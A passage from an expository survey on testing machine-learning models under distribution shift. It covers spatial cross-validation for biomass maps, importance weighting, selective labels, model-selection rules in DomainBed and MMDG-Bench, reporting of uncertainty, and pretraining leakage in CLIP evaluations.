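The pessimism depends partly on the distance Wadoux and colleagues chose. They kept test and training cells about 350 km apart, slightly more than the range of correlation, in an area measuring 928 by 1,642 km. A smaller distance would have made the test easier. They themselves criticise spatial methods for depending on such choices.

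The two studies agree that random folds are too optimistic when the plots are clustered, as they are in central Africa. They differ on what the score should describe. Deleting everything within 100 km shows how well the model predicts at places at least 100 km from the nearest plot, which is useful to know before mapping a region with no plots. The accuracy of a whole map depends on how many of its cells are that remote. Suppose half the cells of the African map are as hard to predict as squares in the random folds, and the other half as hard as those in the held-out clusters. The typical error over the map is then √((56.5² + 77.5²)/2), or about 68 tonnes per hectare, which is higher than the random-fold estimate and lower than the held-out-cluster estimate.

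Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, propose to choose the test according to the map. The procedure is:

1. Compute the distance from each map cell to its nearest field plot.
2. Divide the plots into folds, and compute the distance from each test plot to the nearest training plot.
3. Adjust the folds until the two sets of distances have similar distributions.

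The result resembles random folds if the plots are spread randomly over the map, and large spatial blocks if the map extends into an unsampled region. Most maps fall between these cases, and Linnenbrink and colleagues argue that methods which adapt in this way give the most reliable estimates over the whole range. They cite several simulations in which spatial cross-validation was too pessimistic unless the plots were strongly clustered, including work by de Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022) in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*.

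However, distance only approximates how difficult a prediction is. Linnenbrink and colleagues note that if the model lacks an important predictor, relationships may differ in a remote region even where the measured conditions look familiar. The method also can't test predictions over distances greater than those between existing plots. If no two plots are more than 200 km apart, no choice of folds can test predictions 500 km away. A probability sample remains the better choice where a designer can collect one.

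### Training on sightings and testing on planned surveys

Ecologists often have two kinds of data about the species in a region. Opportunistic sightings, such as those in the GBIF database, come from people who recorded a plant or animal wherever they happened to be. In a planned survey, trained observers visit chosen sites and record which species they find and which they do not. Researchers can build a benchmark by training models on the sightings and testing them on the surveys.

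Elith and colleagues published a collection of this kind in 2020, with species from six regions, and Valavi and colleagues used it in 2022 to compare modelling methods. GeoPlant, a larger and more recent dataset of European plants, also has survey data for testing. It includes some surveys for training too, which a designer should leave out to measure the effect of biased sightings.

Suppose a region has 1,000 squares, half of them near roads, and a plant grows in 100 squares near roads and 100 elsewhere. If people report it from 50 of the squares where it grows near roads but only 5 of those elsewhere, a model trained on the sightings would learn that the plant prefers roadsides, an error this design can reveal.

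Sightings don't show where a species is absent, so a test on held-out sightings has to compare them with random squares from the region. A model that only ranks squares near roads above the rest would reach an AUC of 0.70 on that test. Its AUC would be 0.50, the same as guessing, on a planned survey that covered squares near roads and squares away from them equally.

This design suits realistic sampling bias because the bias in the training data is real, so the designer doesn't have to invent a selection rule like the one in the mechanics benchmark, or even know the true one. The test sites don't depend on where people reported the species, so the test does not reward a model for predicting where observers go.

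A planned survey may not be a probability sample, though, because its organisers may have favoured nature reserves or left out private land. Observers can also miss a species that is present, and if the surveys and the sightings come from different decades, the species may have moved in between. The designer should therefore publish the rule for choosing survey sites along with the scores.

### Weighting a selected test set

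If a new survey is impossible, the designer can give more weight to the kinds of test case that selection made too rare. This is importance weighting. The weight of a case with features x is

w(x) = share of such cases in the target population / share of such cases in the test set

If the test set is a selected sample of the target population, this weight is proportional to 1/P(S=1 | x) by the selection formula, so a case half as likely to be selected counts twice as much. The weighted score is the sum of each case's weight times its score, divided by the sum of the weights.

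Suppose a test set has 100 plots, of which 90 are near roads, although only half of the region is.

| | Near roads | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Test plots | 90 | 10 |
| Share of the region | 50% | 50% |
| Weight per plot | 0.56 | 5 |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 60% |

The raw score is 87%, but the weighted score is 75%, which is the accuracy over the whole region. The correction makes the score less precise, because half of it now depends on ten plots. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

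(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / 277.8 = 36

The weighted score is thus about as precise as a score from 36 plots drawn at random from the region. Its standard error is slightly larger, at 7.9 points compared with 7.2, because accuracy also varies more among the plots with large weights. Visiting 40 more plots away from roads would cut the standard error to 3.8 points if the accuracies stayed the same, so a little extra fieldwork there can improve precision more than a better formula.

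With many features, the designer can't simply count the cases of each kind. A common solution is to train a classifier to distinguish test cases from a sample of the target population. The sample doesn't need labels. The designer then weights each test case in proportion to g/(1 − g), where g is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the case came from the target population. A few cases may get very large weights. Capping these makes the score more stable but restores some of the bias.

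### When weighting fails

Weighting requires that the recorded features account for every cause of selection that also affects the model's accuracy, and that every kind of case in the target population has some chance of entering the test set.

Both can fail. Suppose 40% of the region in the example is steep ground away from roads, the surveyors never climbed it, and the model's accuracy there is only 30%. The ten plots away from roads are all on flat ground, which makes up the remaining 10% of the region. The true accuracy is 63% (0.5 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% + 0.4 × 30%), but weighting by distance from roads still gives 75%.

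If the records don't include slope, the designer could not tell from the test data that anything was wrong. Having a few steep plots among the ten would not help much either, because the designer would not know to give them more weight. If the records do include slope, the designer can see that 40% of the region has no test plots, but reweighting the existing plots cannot fix that.

The designer can still report the range of accuracies that the data support. Accuracy is 85% on the 60% of the region with test plots and could be anything from 0 to 100% on the rest, so accuracy over the whole region lies between 51% and 91%. This range is more useful than a precise figure that assumes the steep ground is like the tested ground.

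Weighting can also work poorly when the weights are based on the wrong quantity. De Bruin and colleagues weighted cross-validation results by local sampling density, but this did not always solve the problem of clustered plots.

### Labels that exist only for selected cases

Sometimes the designer has inputs for everyone but labels for only some people. For example, a bank sees repayment only for the borrowers it approved. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. It makes testing difficult because a new model may approve people whom the bank has always refused.

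One solution uses differences in how lenient decision-makers are. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applicants at random. The lenient officer approves 900 and the strict one 600. The benchmark designer takes the lenient officer's 900 borrowers, whose repayments are all known, and removes the 300 that the model rates riskiest. If 30 of the remaining 600 defaulted, compared with 42 of the strict officer's 600, the model has made the better selection. The comparison is fair even if the officers relied on impressions that aren't in the file, because applicants were assigned to them at random. It can't show how the model would treat the 100 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

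Ulichney and Coston address a harder case, in which labels are missing and the model will also serve a different population. Let D = 1 if a case in the source data has a label, let π(x) be the probability of this for a case with features x, and let L be the model's loss. The target risk is then

E_source [ (p_target(x) / p_source(x)) · (D / π(x)) · L ]

The first factor corrects for the change of population and the second for the missing labels. For example, if a type of patient is twice as common at the new hospital as at the old one, and doctors at the old one tested a quarter of such patients, each tested patient of that type gets a weight of 2 × 4 = 8.

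Multiplying two estimated weights can make the result very unstable. Ulichney and Coston therefore also train a model to predict the loss from the features. They average its predictions over the new hospital's unlabelled patients, and use the weights only to correct the model's errors, which they measure on labelled patients. With enough data, the result is accurate if either the loss model or the weights are accurate. They estimate both on separate data from the evaluation cases.

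They tested the method on records of intensive-care patients from several US hospitals. They trained a prediction model on data from one hospital, then used the method to estimate the model's error at three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. They simulated the outcomes so that the true error was known. Older patients had a higher risk but were less likely to have a label.

The combined method had the smallest bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the change of population overestimated the error, and the bias grew as labels depended more on age. Correcting only for the missing labels worked at a comparison hospital with typical patients but was biased at the others. The combined method's advantage was smaller when Ulichney and Coston also took random variation into account. At two hospitals, one of the simpler methods had a similar overall error to the combined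 method, and at the third the results were too uncertain to separate the methods.

They repeated the comparison with real laboratory results, which exist only if a doctor ordered the test. For a blood marker of heart problems, the combined method estimated a much larger prediction error at two hospitals than the unadjusted data did. Nobody knows what the tests that doctors did not order would have shown, so this comparison can show that the choice of correction matters but not which estimate is right.

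In further simulations, a hidden variable influenced both the outcome and the chance of having a label. All the methods became more biased as its influence grew. This is a serious limitation in medicine, because doctors often order a test when a patient looks unwell in a way that the records don't capture.

The most reliable remedy is to label a random sample of the people who would normally go unlabelled. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants as usual, plus a random 20 of the other 400. Each of those 20 then gets a weight of 20, and no hidden variable can bias the result. The effective sample size is only 116, although 620 people have labels. A bank may not want to make 20 risky loans, and in medicine the extra tests must be safe and acceptable to patients. Even so, a small random sample provides evidence about the applicants a bank would normally refuse, which more data on the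 usual approvals cannot replace.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled cases alone. Some use the model's confidence, while others measure how often several models agree. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. They judged each method by how well it ranked the models, and counted it as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between its estimates and true accuracy exceeded 0.7.

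| Dataset | Kind of shift | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise, blur and similar damage to images | 9 |
| NICO++ | New backgrounds | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | New collection of similar images | 5 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group only | 1 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 0 |
| CelebA | Worst group only | 0 |

The methods did worst on the groups that contradict a spurious association, where many of the correlations were negative. One reason is that a model can be confidently wrong about these cases. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may predict with high confidence that a blond man isn't blond. The researchers did not see this failure when they tested the methods on single object classes without a strong spurious association.

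The 1,000-case example shows why unlabelled data may not be enough. If the first feature is the only input, unlabelled cases from the selected data and from the population look the same. A model trained on the selected data would be 90% confident in every prediction on both, so its average confidence would not change when its accuracy fell to 50% on the population. No method could detect that fall from the inputs alone, but testing the model on a random sample of 50 labelled cases from the population almost certainly would.

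## Choosing models and reporting scores

A random sample of labelled cases can give a fair score for one finished model, but a benchmark compares training methods, and each method can produce many models. Experimenters choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, before training and save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during it. The published score is for one checkpoint from one choice of hyperparameters. In the 1,000-case example, the choice of validation data alone moved that score from 50% to 80%.

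Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. They built DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. It is a test suite with nine training methods and seven image datasets, each divided into environments. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. For every method and hidden environment, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings, then chose among the 20 in three ways.

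### DomainBed's three rules

| Rule | How it scores a setting | What it assumes | What it reveals about the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | Train on 80% of each training environment, then test on the other 20% of all of them pooled | Test cases resemble training cases | Nothing |
| Leave one environment out | Omit each training environment in turn, test on the omitted one and average the scores; retrain the winner on all of them | All the environments come from one wider population of environments | Nothing |
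| Test-environment validation (the "oracle") | Test on a labelled fifth of the test environment | Labels from the test environment exist before deployment | One accuracy figure per setting |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited the oracle to the final checkpoint and 20 accuracy figures per method. They scored the chosen model on the other four fifths of the test environment, so a lucky result on the validation cases could not inflate its score. Even so, they don't consider the oracle a valid benchmarking method, because it needs labels that domain generalisation assumes are missing.

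The table below gives accuracies in per cent. The Colored MNIST column averages over that dataset's three environments, each hidden in turn. TerraIncognita consists of camera-trap photographs from four locations.

| Rule | ERM, all seven datasets | Best other method, all seven | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 47.2 |
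| Leave one environment out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 46.2 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 52.7 |

Under every rule, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example scoring 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning raised ERM's scores. Earlier papers therefore probably compared their methods with a weak version of ERM.

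In several cases, the model-selection rule affects the score more than the method does. On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points with oracle selection, but doesn't beat it with training-environment validation. On TerraIncognita, ERM scores 5.5 points higher with oracle selection than with training-environment validation. Researchers could therefore report a 5.5-point improvement there for a method identical to ERM if they used oracle selection and copied ERM's score from a paper that used training-environment validation.

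### Why a held-out training environment may not help

In DomainBed, leaving out an environment for validation chose worse models than ordinary validation, even though it imitates deployment. ERM scored 3.2 points lower, mostly because of Colored MNIST, and without that dataset the gap is 0.8 points. Colored MNIST has only two training environments, so leaving one out means training on the other alone, which contains no evidence that the relation between colour and label can change. If the omitted environment has the opposite relation, a network that has learned its training data well does worse there than one that has learned almost nothing, which scores about 50%. Leaving out an environment may then favour settings under which the network barely learns.

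Averaging over the omitted environments can also hide a low score in one of them. Suppose colour matches the label in 90%, 80% and 70% of cases in three training environments, and shape matches it in 75% of cases in each. A rule based on colour has higher average accuracy than one based on shape (80% against 75%), but lower accuracy in the worst environment (70% against 75%). A selection method that gives extra weight to low scores would choose the shape rule.

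Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested rules of this kind. One gave equal weight to the average and the lowest score over the omitted environments. Compared with pooled validation, it lowered accuracy on product reviews by 0.34 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.65) and made no clear difference on PACS. Zaveri then used two other image datasets to design a second rule:

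1. Train 64 settings and keep the 16 that score best on pooled validation data.
2. For each of the 16, leave out each training environment in turn.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average score minus the standard deviation across the omitted environments.

Zaveri fixed this rule before testing it on TerraIncognita and on SVIRO, a set of car interior images with ten environments. The rule beat pooled validation in five test environments and lost in nine. The average difference was +0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96. In all 14 cases, the setting it chose scored better on the omitted training environments than the one pooled validation chose, as intended, but the improvement didn't carry over to most of the test environments.

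This result comes from one rule, one pretrained network and short training, and the interval doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Still, a benchmark designer shouldn't assume that the more realistic-looking rule is better. A validation environment that is never used for training, like the fourth hospital in Camelyon17, avoids one of the difficulties Zaveri identifies, because the models scored on it have trained on all the training environments.

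### What has changed since 2020

Papers still use different rules for choosing models. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) tries 20 settings with three runs each and selects by training-environment validation. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also tries 20 but selects with the oracle. *Moment Alignment* (2025) tries five and reports oracle results in its main text, arguing that nobody would deploy a model without checking it on a little data from the new environment. This fairly describes careful practice, but someone with labels from the new environment could also train on them, so the proper comparison would include ERM given the same labels.

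Copying baseline scores from earlier papers can also distort comparisons between methods. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists a previously published ERM score of 46.1% on TerraIncognita alongside 49.0% from its own rerun. For another method, IB-ERM, the published score is 56.4% and the rerun score is 50.3%. IB-ERM's lead over ERM therefore shrinks from 10.3 points with the published scores to 1.3 with the reruns.

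MMDG-Bench, from May 2026, is the largest recent check on images, sound and other sensors together. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on six datasets to compare ERM with eight specialised methods, using training-environment validation throughout. The last column gives results for a model trained on data from the test environment, and all figures are accuracies in per cent.

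| Task | Change between environments | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking actions, from video and sound | Kitchen | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 71.1 |
| Everyday actions, from video and sound | Humans, animals or cartoons | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 92.8 |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | Rotation speed | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 |
| Positive or negative sentiment, from video, sound and text | Dataset and language | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 |

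Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which fits the second and fourth rows but hardly the other two. Three methods, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, beat ERM's average in all ten comparisons with several training environments, counting each combination of sensors separately. Many of those comparisons share data, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent wins. Still, the pattern differs from DomainBed's, where the best method was within a point of ERM.

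Two details of the set-up favour the specialised methods. First, the winner in the last-but-one column was picked after the test, so part of its lead may be luck. Second, the published list of searched hyperparameters includes none for ERM. The search tried the default and ten random settings for each specialised method, while ERM apparently ran with the shared learning rate and batch size. DomainBed tried 20 settings for ERM.

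The advantage also depended on the network. When Dong and colleagues switched to transformer networks for video and sound, MOOSA fell about a point below ERM on both action datasets. JAT stayed ahead, by 0.04 points on the kitchen dataset and 1.5 points on the everyday-action dataset. MBCD, the best method on the kitchen dataset, came last on the motor dataset. A designer who tests on one dataset with one network may therefore get a ranking that doesn't hold for others.

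Adding training environments helped more than changing the method. ERM gained 8.5 points on the kitchens when trained on two instead of one, and 27 points on the motors when trained on three speeds instead of one. The best change of method gained 5.1 points on the kitchens and 8.3 on the motors. Dong and colleagues credit the diversity of the sources, but they did not hold the number of training cases fixed, so the extra environments also added cases.

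Results from phone sensors are closer to those of 2020. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and climbing stairs. Alternative training objectives rarely beat ERM consistently, although some combinations of objective, network design and pretraining did better than any one change alone. Checkpoint selection was a bottleneck. For the fullest combinations, validation on the training environments recovered only 53% of the gain that an oracle choice would have given on new datasets, and 26% when the phone moved to a new position on the body.

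### How each measure can mislead

Suppose a rare group makes up 2% of the cases in an ID test and 10% of those in an OOD test, and three models have the following accuracies.

| Model | Common cases | Rare cases | ID average | OOD average | ID–OOD gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 89.0% | 85.0% | 4.0 points | 40% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 79.8% | 79.0% | 0.8 points | 70% |
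| C | 60% | 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 | 60% |

Model A has the best OOD average but is wrong about most of the rare cases. Model C has the smallest gap but is worse than B on every kind of case. Its gap is zero only because its ID accuracy is so low; the robust methods in *TableShift* showed a milder version of this. Model B has the best worst-group accuracy and is a sensible choice if errors on rare cases are serious. But the same measure ranks C above A, although C makes four times as many errors on the common cases. If the accuracy and size of each group are published, readers can calculate the average that suits their own deployment.

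Averages over environments can hide just as much. ERM's average accuracy on Colored MNIST is 52%, which is close to chance for two classes. In Salaudeen and Koyejo's comparison, it scored 10% in the environment where the link between colour and label reverses, so it probably scored about 73% in each of the other two.

How an experimenter weights the environments can change the sign of a result. Zaveri's rule gained 0.44 points on TerraIncognita's four environments and lost 0.25 on SVIRO's ten. The average is the +0.10 reported above if each dataset gets equal weight, but −0.05 if each environment does. Either weighting is reasonable, but the experimenter should choose one before seeing the scores.

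For regression, a raw error is hard to interpret without the spread of the target. On the mechanics data, dividing the error by the target's standard deviation reversed the order of difficulty of the test sets. This ratio can also mislead. If an engineer can tolerate errors of 12 units, an error of 10 is acceptable whether the standard deviation is 20 or 50, but the ratio is 50% in the first case and 20% in the second. Reports should therefore give the raw error, the standard deviation and the error of always predicting the training mean.

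MMDG-Bench does not report these figures. Its sentiment scores run from −3 to +3, and ERM's average absolute error on the Chinese videos was 1.82. Dong and colleagues read such errors as poor performance, but even a model trained on those videos had an error of 1.32. Without the spread of the target, readers cannot tell how much better either model is than always predicting the same value.

### Training runs, test cases and environments

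A score would change if the experimenter retrained the model or sampled different test cases or environments. Each source of variation needs its own estimate.

Training again changes the random starting weights and the order of the cases. On everyday actions, MOOSA averaged 70.95% over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, and ERM 68.93% with 1.59. The standard error of the difference is

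√((1.26² + 1.59²)/3) = 1.17 points

With so few runs, a 95% interval for the 2-point difference is about −1 to +5. MOOSA ranked above ERM with all three random seeds, but if the methods were equally good, one of them would still rank higher with all three a quarter of the time.

Dong and colleagues searched for hyperparameters once and then retrained models with the chosen values, so their standard deviations also leave out variation from the random search, in which a method may get good values by chance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the entire study three times, with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, which is better practice when computing time allows.

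Variation between test cases is easier to calculate. Suppose a model is right on 87% of the 642 test cases in its worst group. The 95% interval is

87% ± 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13/642) = 87% ± 2.6 points

The interval for a second model that scores 89% on the same cases overlaps this one, but that doesn't settle which model is better. Suppose the second model is right on 26 cases that the first gets wrong, and the first is right on 13 that the second gets wrong. Only these 39 cases distinguish the models. The difference in their scores is 13/642, or 2.0 points, with a standard error of about √39/642, or 1.0 point, so the interval is 2.0 ± 1.9. Treating the scores as if they came from separate test sets would give ± 3.6. Benchmarks should publish each model's prediction for every test case so that readers can calculate the narrower interval.

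Neither calculation covers new environments. The formula given earlier for hospitals extends to training runs. Let τ be the standard deviation of accuracy between environments and σ that between runs, with m environments, r runs and N test cases in total. If the same runs are tested everywhere, the standard error is approximately

√(τ²/m + σ²/r + p(1 − p)/N)

Take an accuracy p of 80%, τ = 5 points and σ = 2 points.

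| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 4 environments, 5 runs, 10,000 test cases | 2.7 points |
| Twice as many test cases | 2.7 points |
| Twice as many runs | 2.6 points |
| Twice as many environments, same number of test cases | 2.0 points |

Even unlimited test cases and runs would leave an error of 2.5 points. The rule's effect ranged from +2.7 points at one camera location to −4.3 in one car. Zaveri therefore treats 14 test environments with five runs each as 14 observations rather than 70. Even these 14 are not fully independent, because models tested in different environments of the same dataset share much of their training data.

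Artificial data make it easy to add environments. Mussard and colleagues tested on 25 pairs of training and test styles per dataset, which cut the standard error of their average scores by 73% compared with existing datasets, in experiments where the methods could adapt to unlabelled test images. However, testing on more painting styles does not measure how much accuracy varies between hospitals.

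### The worst of many small groups

Another problem is that measured worst-group accuracy tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. The table shows the worst-group accuracy an experimenter should expect to measure when a model's true accuracy is 87% in every group.

| Number of groups | 25 test cases per group | 642 test cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.9% | 85.6% |
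| 20 | 73.4% | 84.5% |

With 20 small groups, a model that is equally accurate on every group appears to have a weak group almost 14 points below its true accuracy. Dividing the same test set more finely widens this gap, because there are more groups and each is smaller. It is therefore unsafe to compare worst-group scores between benchmarks with different numbers of groups, or to conclude from a lower score that extra groups made the task harder.

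Groups this small are common. In a diabetes dataset used in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), almost half the groups formed by combining personal characteristics have fewer than 25 cases. The paper proposes using a regression model to estimate all the groups' scores together instead of estimating each separately.

A simpler remedy is to find the worst group on validation data and then measure its accuracy on separate test data. This gives an unbiased score for that group, but if the validation data is noisy, the model may actually do worse on another group. Averaging the scores of several of the worst groups, as Mussard and colleagues did when choosing hyperparameters, reduces the noise but does not remove all of the bias. If a group matters in its own right, the only real solution is to collect more cases from it.

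### What a report should contain

- The rule for choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints, and the labelled data it used. Oracle results belong in a separate table, with the number of labels and of accuracy figures the experimenters saw.
- The settings searched and the number tried for each method, including ERM.
- The network, its pretrained weights and the data augmentation.
- ERM's score from a new run under the same rule, not one copied from another paper.
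- ID and OOD scores side by side, with the score of a constant prediction and, where the data allow, of a model trained on the test environment.
- The accuracy and number of test cases for every group and environment, and the weights behind any average.
- For regression, the raw error, the standard deviation of the target and the error of always predicting the training mean.
- The number of training runs, whether each included a new hyperparameter search, and whether the figure after "±" is a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval.
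- The difference between methods in each environment, with an interval based on the number of environments if there are enough of them.
- Each model's prediction for every test case, in a public file.

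## Testing pretrained models whose training data are unknown

A test set is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set, and so far the benchmark designer has mostly known both. Many models now start from a network that someone else pretrained, often on hundreds of millions of images and captions from the web. A photograph of a cow on a beach may then be outside the benchmark's training distribution but among the images used to pretrain the network.

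Pretraining data may contain the test image itself, a cropped copy of it, or images of the same kind, such as sketches of other animals. They may also contain enough counterexamples to weaken a bias that the designer built into the benchmark. In the 1,000-case example, feature and label match in 90% of the 500 selected cases. If a model had already learned from 10,000 unselected cases, the two would match in only 52% of all the cases it had seen (5,450 of 10,500). A good score on the reversed test would then reveal little about the training method.

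### How much of a score comes from pretraining

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, examined a ResNet-50 network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, the usual starting point for DomainBed-style tests. They trained it further either by fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, or by linear probing, which updates only the last layer and so relies much more on pretraining. The table gives accuracy on environments absent from the further training.

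| Test environment | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, photographs | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Office-Home, average of four | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| VLCS, average of four | 76.0% | 77.1% |

A fine-tuned model learns more from the training environments than a linear probe does, but fine-tuning helped much more on sketches than on photographs. In most cases, linear probing did better relative to fine-tuning when the test environment more closely resembled ImageNet. In four test environments, accuracy also rose as Yu and colleagues froze more of the network's layers.

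They call this leakage of test information. The experiments show that much of the accuracy on photographs comes from pretraining, but they don't show that the network had seen the test images. Linear probing can also outperform fine-tuning because fine-tuning distorts features that were already good, as earlier theory predicts. In either case, a method could rank higher by preserving pretrained features rather than by learning from the differences between environments.

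Yu and colleagues therefore recommend training from scratch or starting from self-supervised weights, which are learned from unlabelled images. With MoCo-v2 self-supervised weights, linear probing scored 43.4% on Office-Home and fine-tuning scored 57.3%. The lower linear-probing score is limited evidence of reduced leakage, because self-supervised features may suit a linear classifier less well and pretraining without labels still uses the photographs.

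They also recommend testing each trained model on several environments. Experimenters who choose settings by looking at test results then need settings that suit all of those environments at once. On three NICO++ test environments, choosing settings this way raised accuracy by 1.26 points when done separately for each environment, and by 0.72 points when done for all three together. On three DomainNet environments, the corresponding gains were 0.82 and 0.53 points.

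They also re-ranked ten methods under the new rules. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, came first with every set of pretrained weights. Fishr, which aligns the variation of gradients between environments, fell from third place to eighth with MoCo-v2 and to sixth with a self-supervised transformer. Many of these changes in rank mean little, because the methods in second to seventh place with the transformer are within 0.4 points of each other. The ranking from scratch had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking from supervised weights, and 0.58 and 0.60 with the rankings from the self-supervised weights. With only ten methods, even 0.60 is below the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 0.65.

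### Training CLIP again without the relevant images

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns to match images with their captions. It can classify a picture without further training, which is called zero-shot classification, by comparing the picture with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest match. CLIP does far better than ImageNet-trained models on sketches and other drawings, but its training data may have included many such images. Researchers can investigate this with open versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions.

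Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first searched for near-duplicates. They found them in LAION-400M for 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, but in ImageNet's training set for only 0.04%. Accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with no close counterpart to 69% on sketches with a near-copy. This correlation could arise because common objects are both easier to recognise and more often drawn, so they went on to change the training data:

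1. They removed duplicates within LAION-400M, which left about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training set.
2. For each test image, they computed its similarity to the nearest ImageNet training image, using the features of an existing CLIP model.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the rest.

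CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8% when it was trained without 8.3 million images that closely resembled the test sketches. Removing them left a training set no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is. Models trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, would be expected to reach only about 14% on the sketches. Close resemblance between training and test images therefore explains only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

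But the pruned data still contained many drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily pruned training set, or more than 11 million, were "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. This time they removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to recognise photographs and renditions, and kept only images classified with very high confidence. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. All the models below trained on about 57 million images.

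| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The random sample is the important control because it shows that a smaller training set doesn't explain the low score. Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on them, and the ratio was similar for training sets of 4 to 57 million images. Even 17.8% may slightly overstate generalisation from photographs, because in a check on separate LAION images, about 5% of those the classifier accepted as photographs were something else.

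As with the African biomass map, deleting the nearest training cases had some effect, but deleting the wider neighbourhood had a much larger one. Someone classifying drawings with a finished CLIP model can still rely on its measured accuracy if the test drawings are representative. But that accuracy isn't evidence that CLIP can handle a style absent from its training data.

### CounterAnimal and other test sets built from failures

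Designers who don't know a pretrained model's biases can look for them in the cases where it fails. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024; not the WhyShift group) did this for animals and their backgrounds. They collected photographs from iNaturalist, a wildlife observation website, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each kind of animal, they then compared one CLIP model's accuracy across backgrounds. They kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than five points. For each of these, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group.

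The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The model used to select them recognised 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% of those on grass. The table gives results for this model and four other versions of CLIP. The last column is the error rate on the hard group divided by the error rate on the easy group.

| Network and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
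|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used to build the set) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 points | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks and cleaner training data make CLIP more robust, because accuracy drops less. But each of the five models has nearly double the error rate on the hard group. The better models make fewer errors everywhere, and it is unclear whether they depend any less on the background.

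One objection to such a test is that it favours models that had no part in building it. Selection by failure can produce a drop in measured accuracy even if the background has no effect. Suppose a model is right on 70% of an animal's photographs against every background, and there are five backgrounds with 100 photographs each. The highest and lowest measured accuracies will differ by about 11 points on average by chance, well above the five-point threshold. The difference would disappear on new photographs, but other models tested on the same photographs would probably show part of it, because a blurred or partly hidden animal is hard for all of them.

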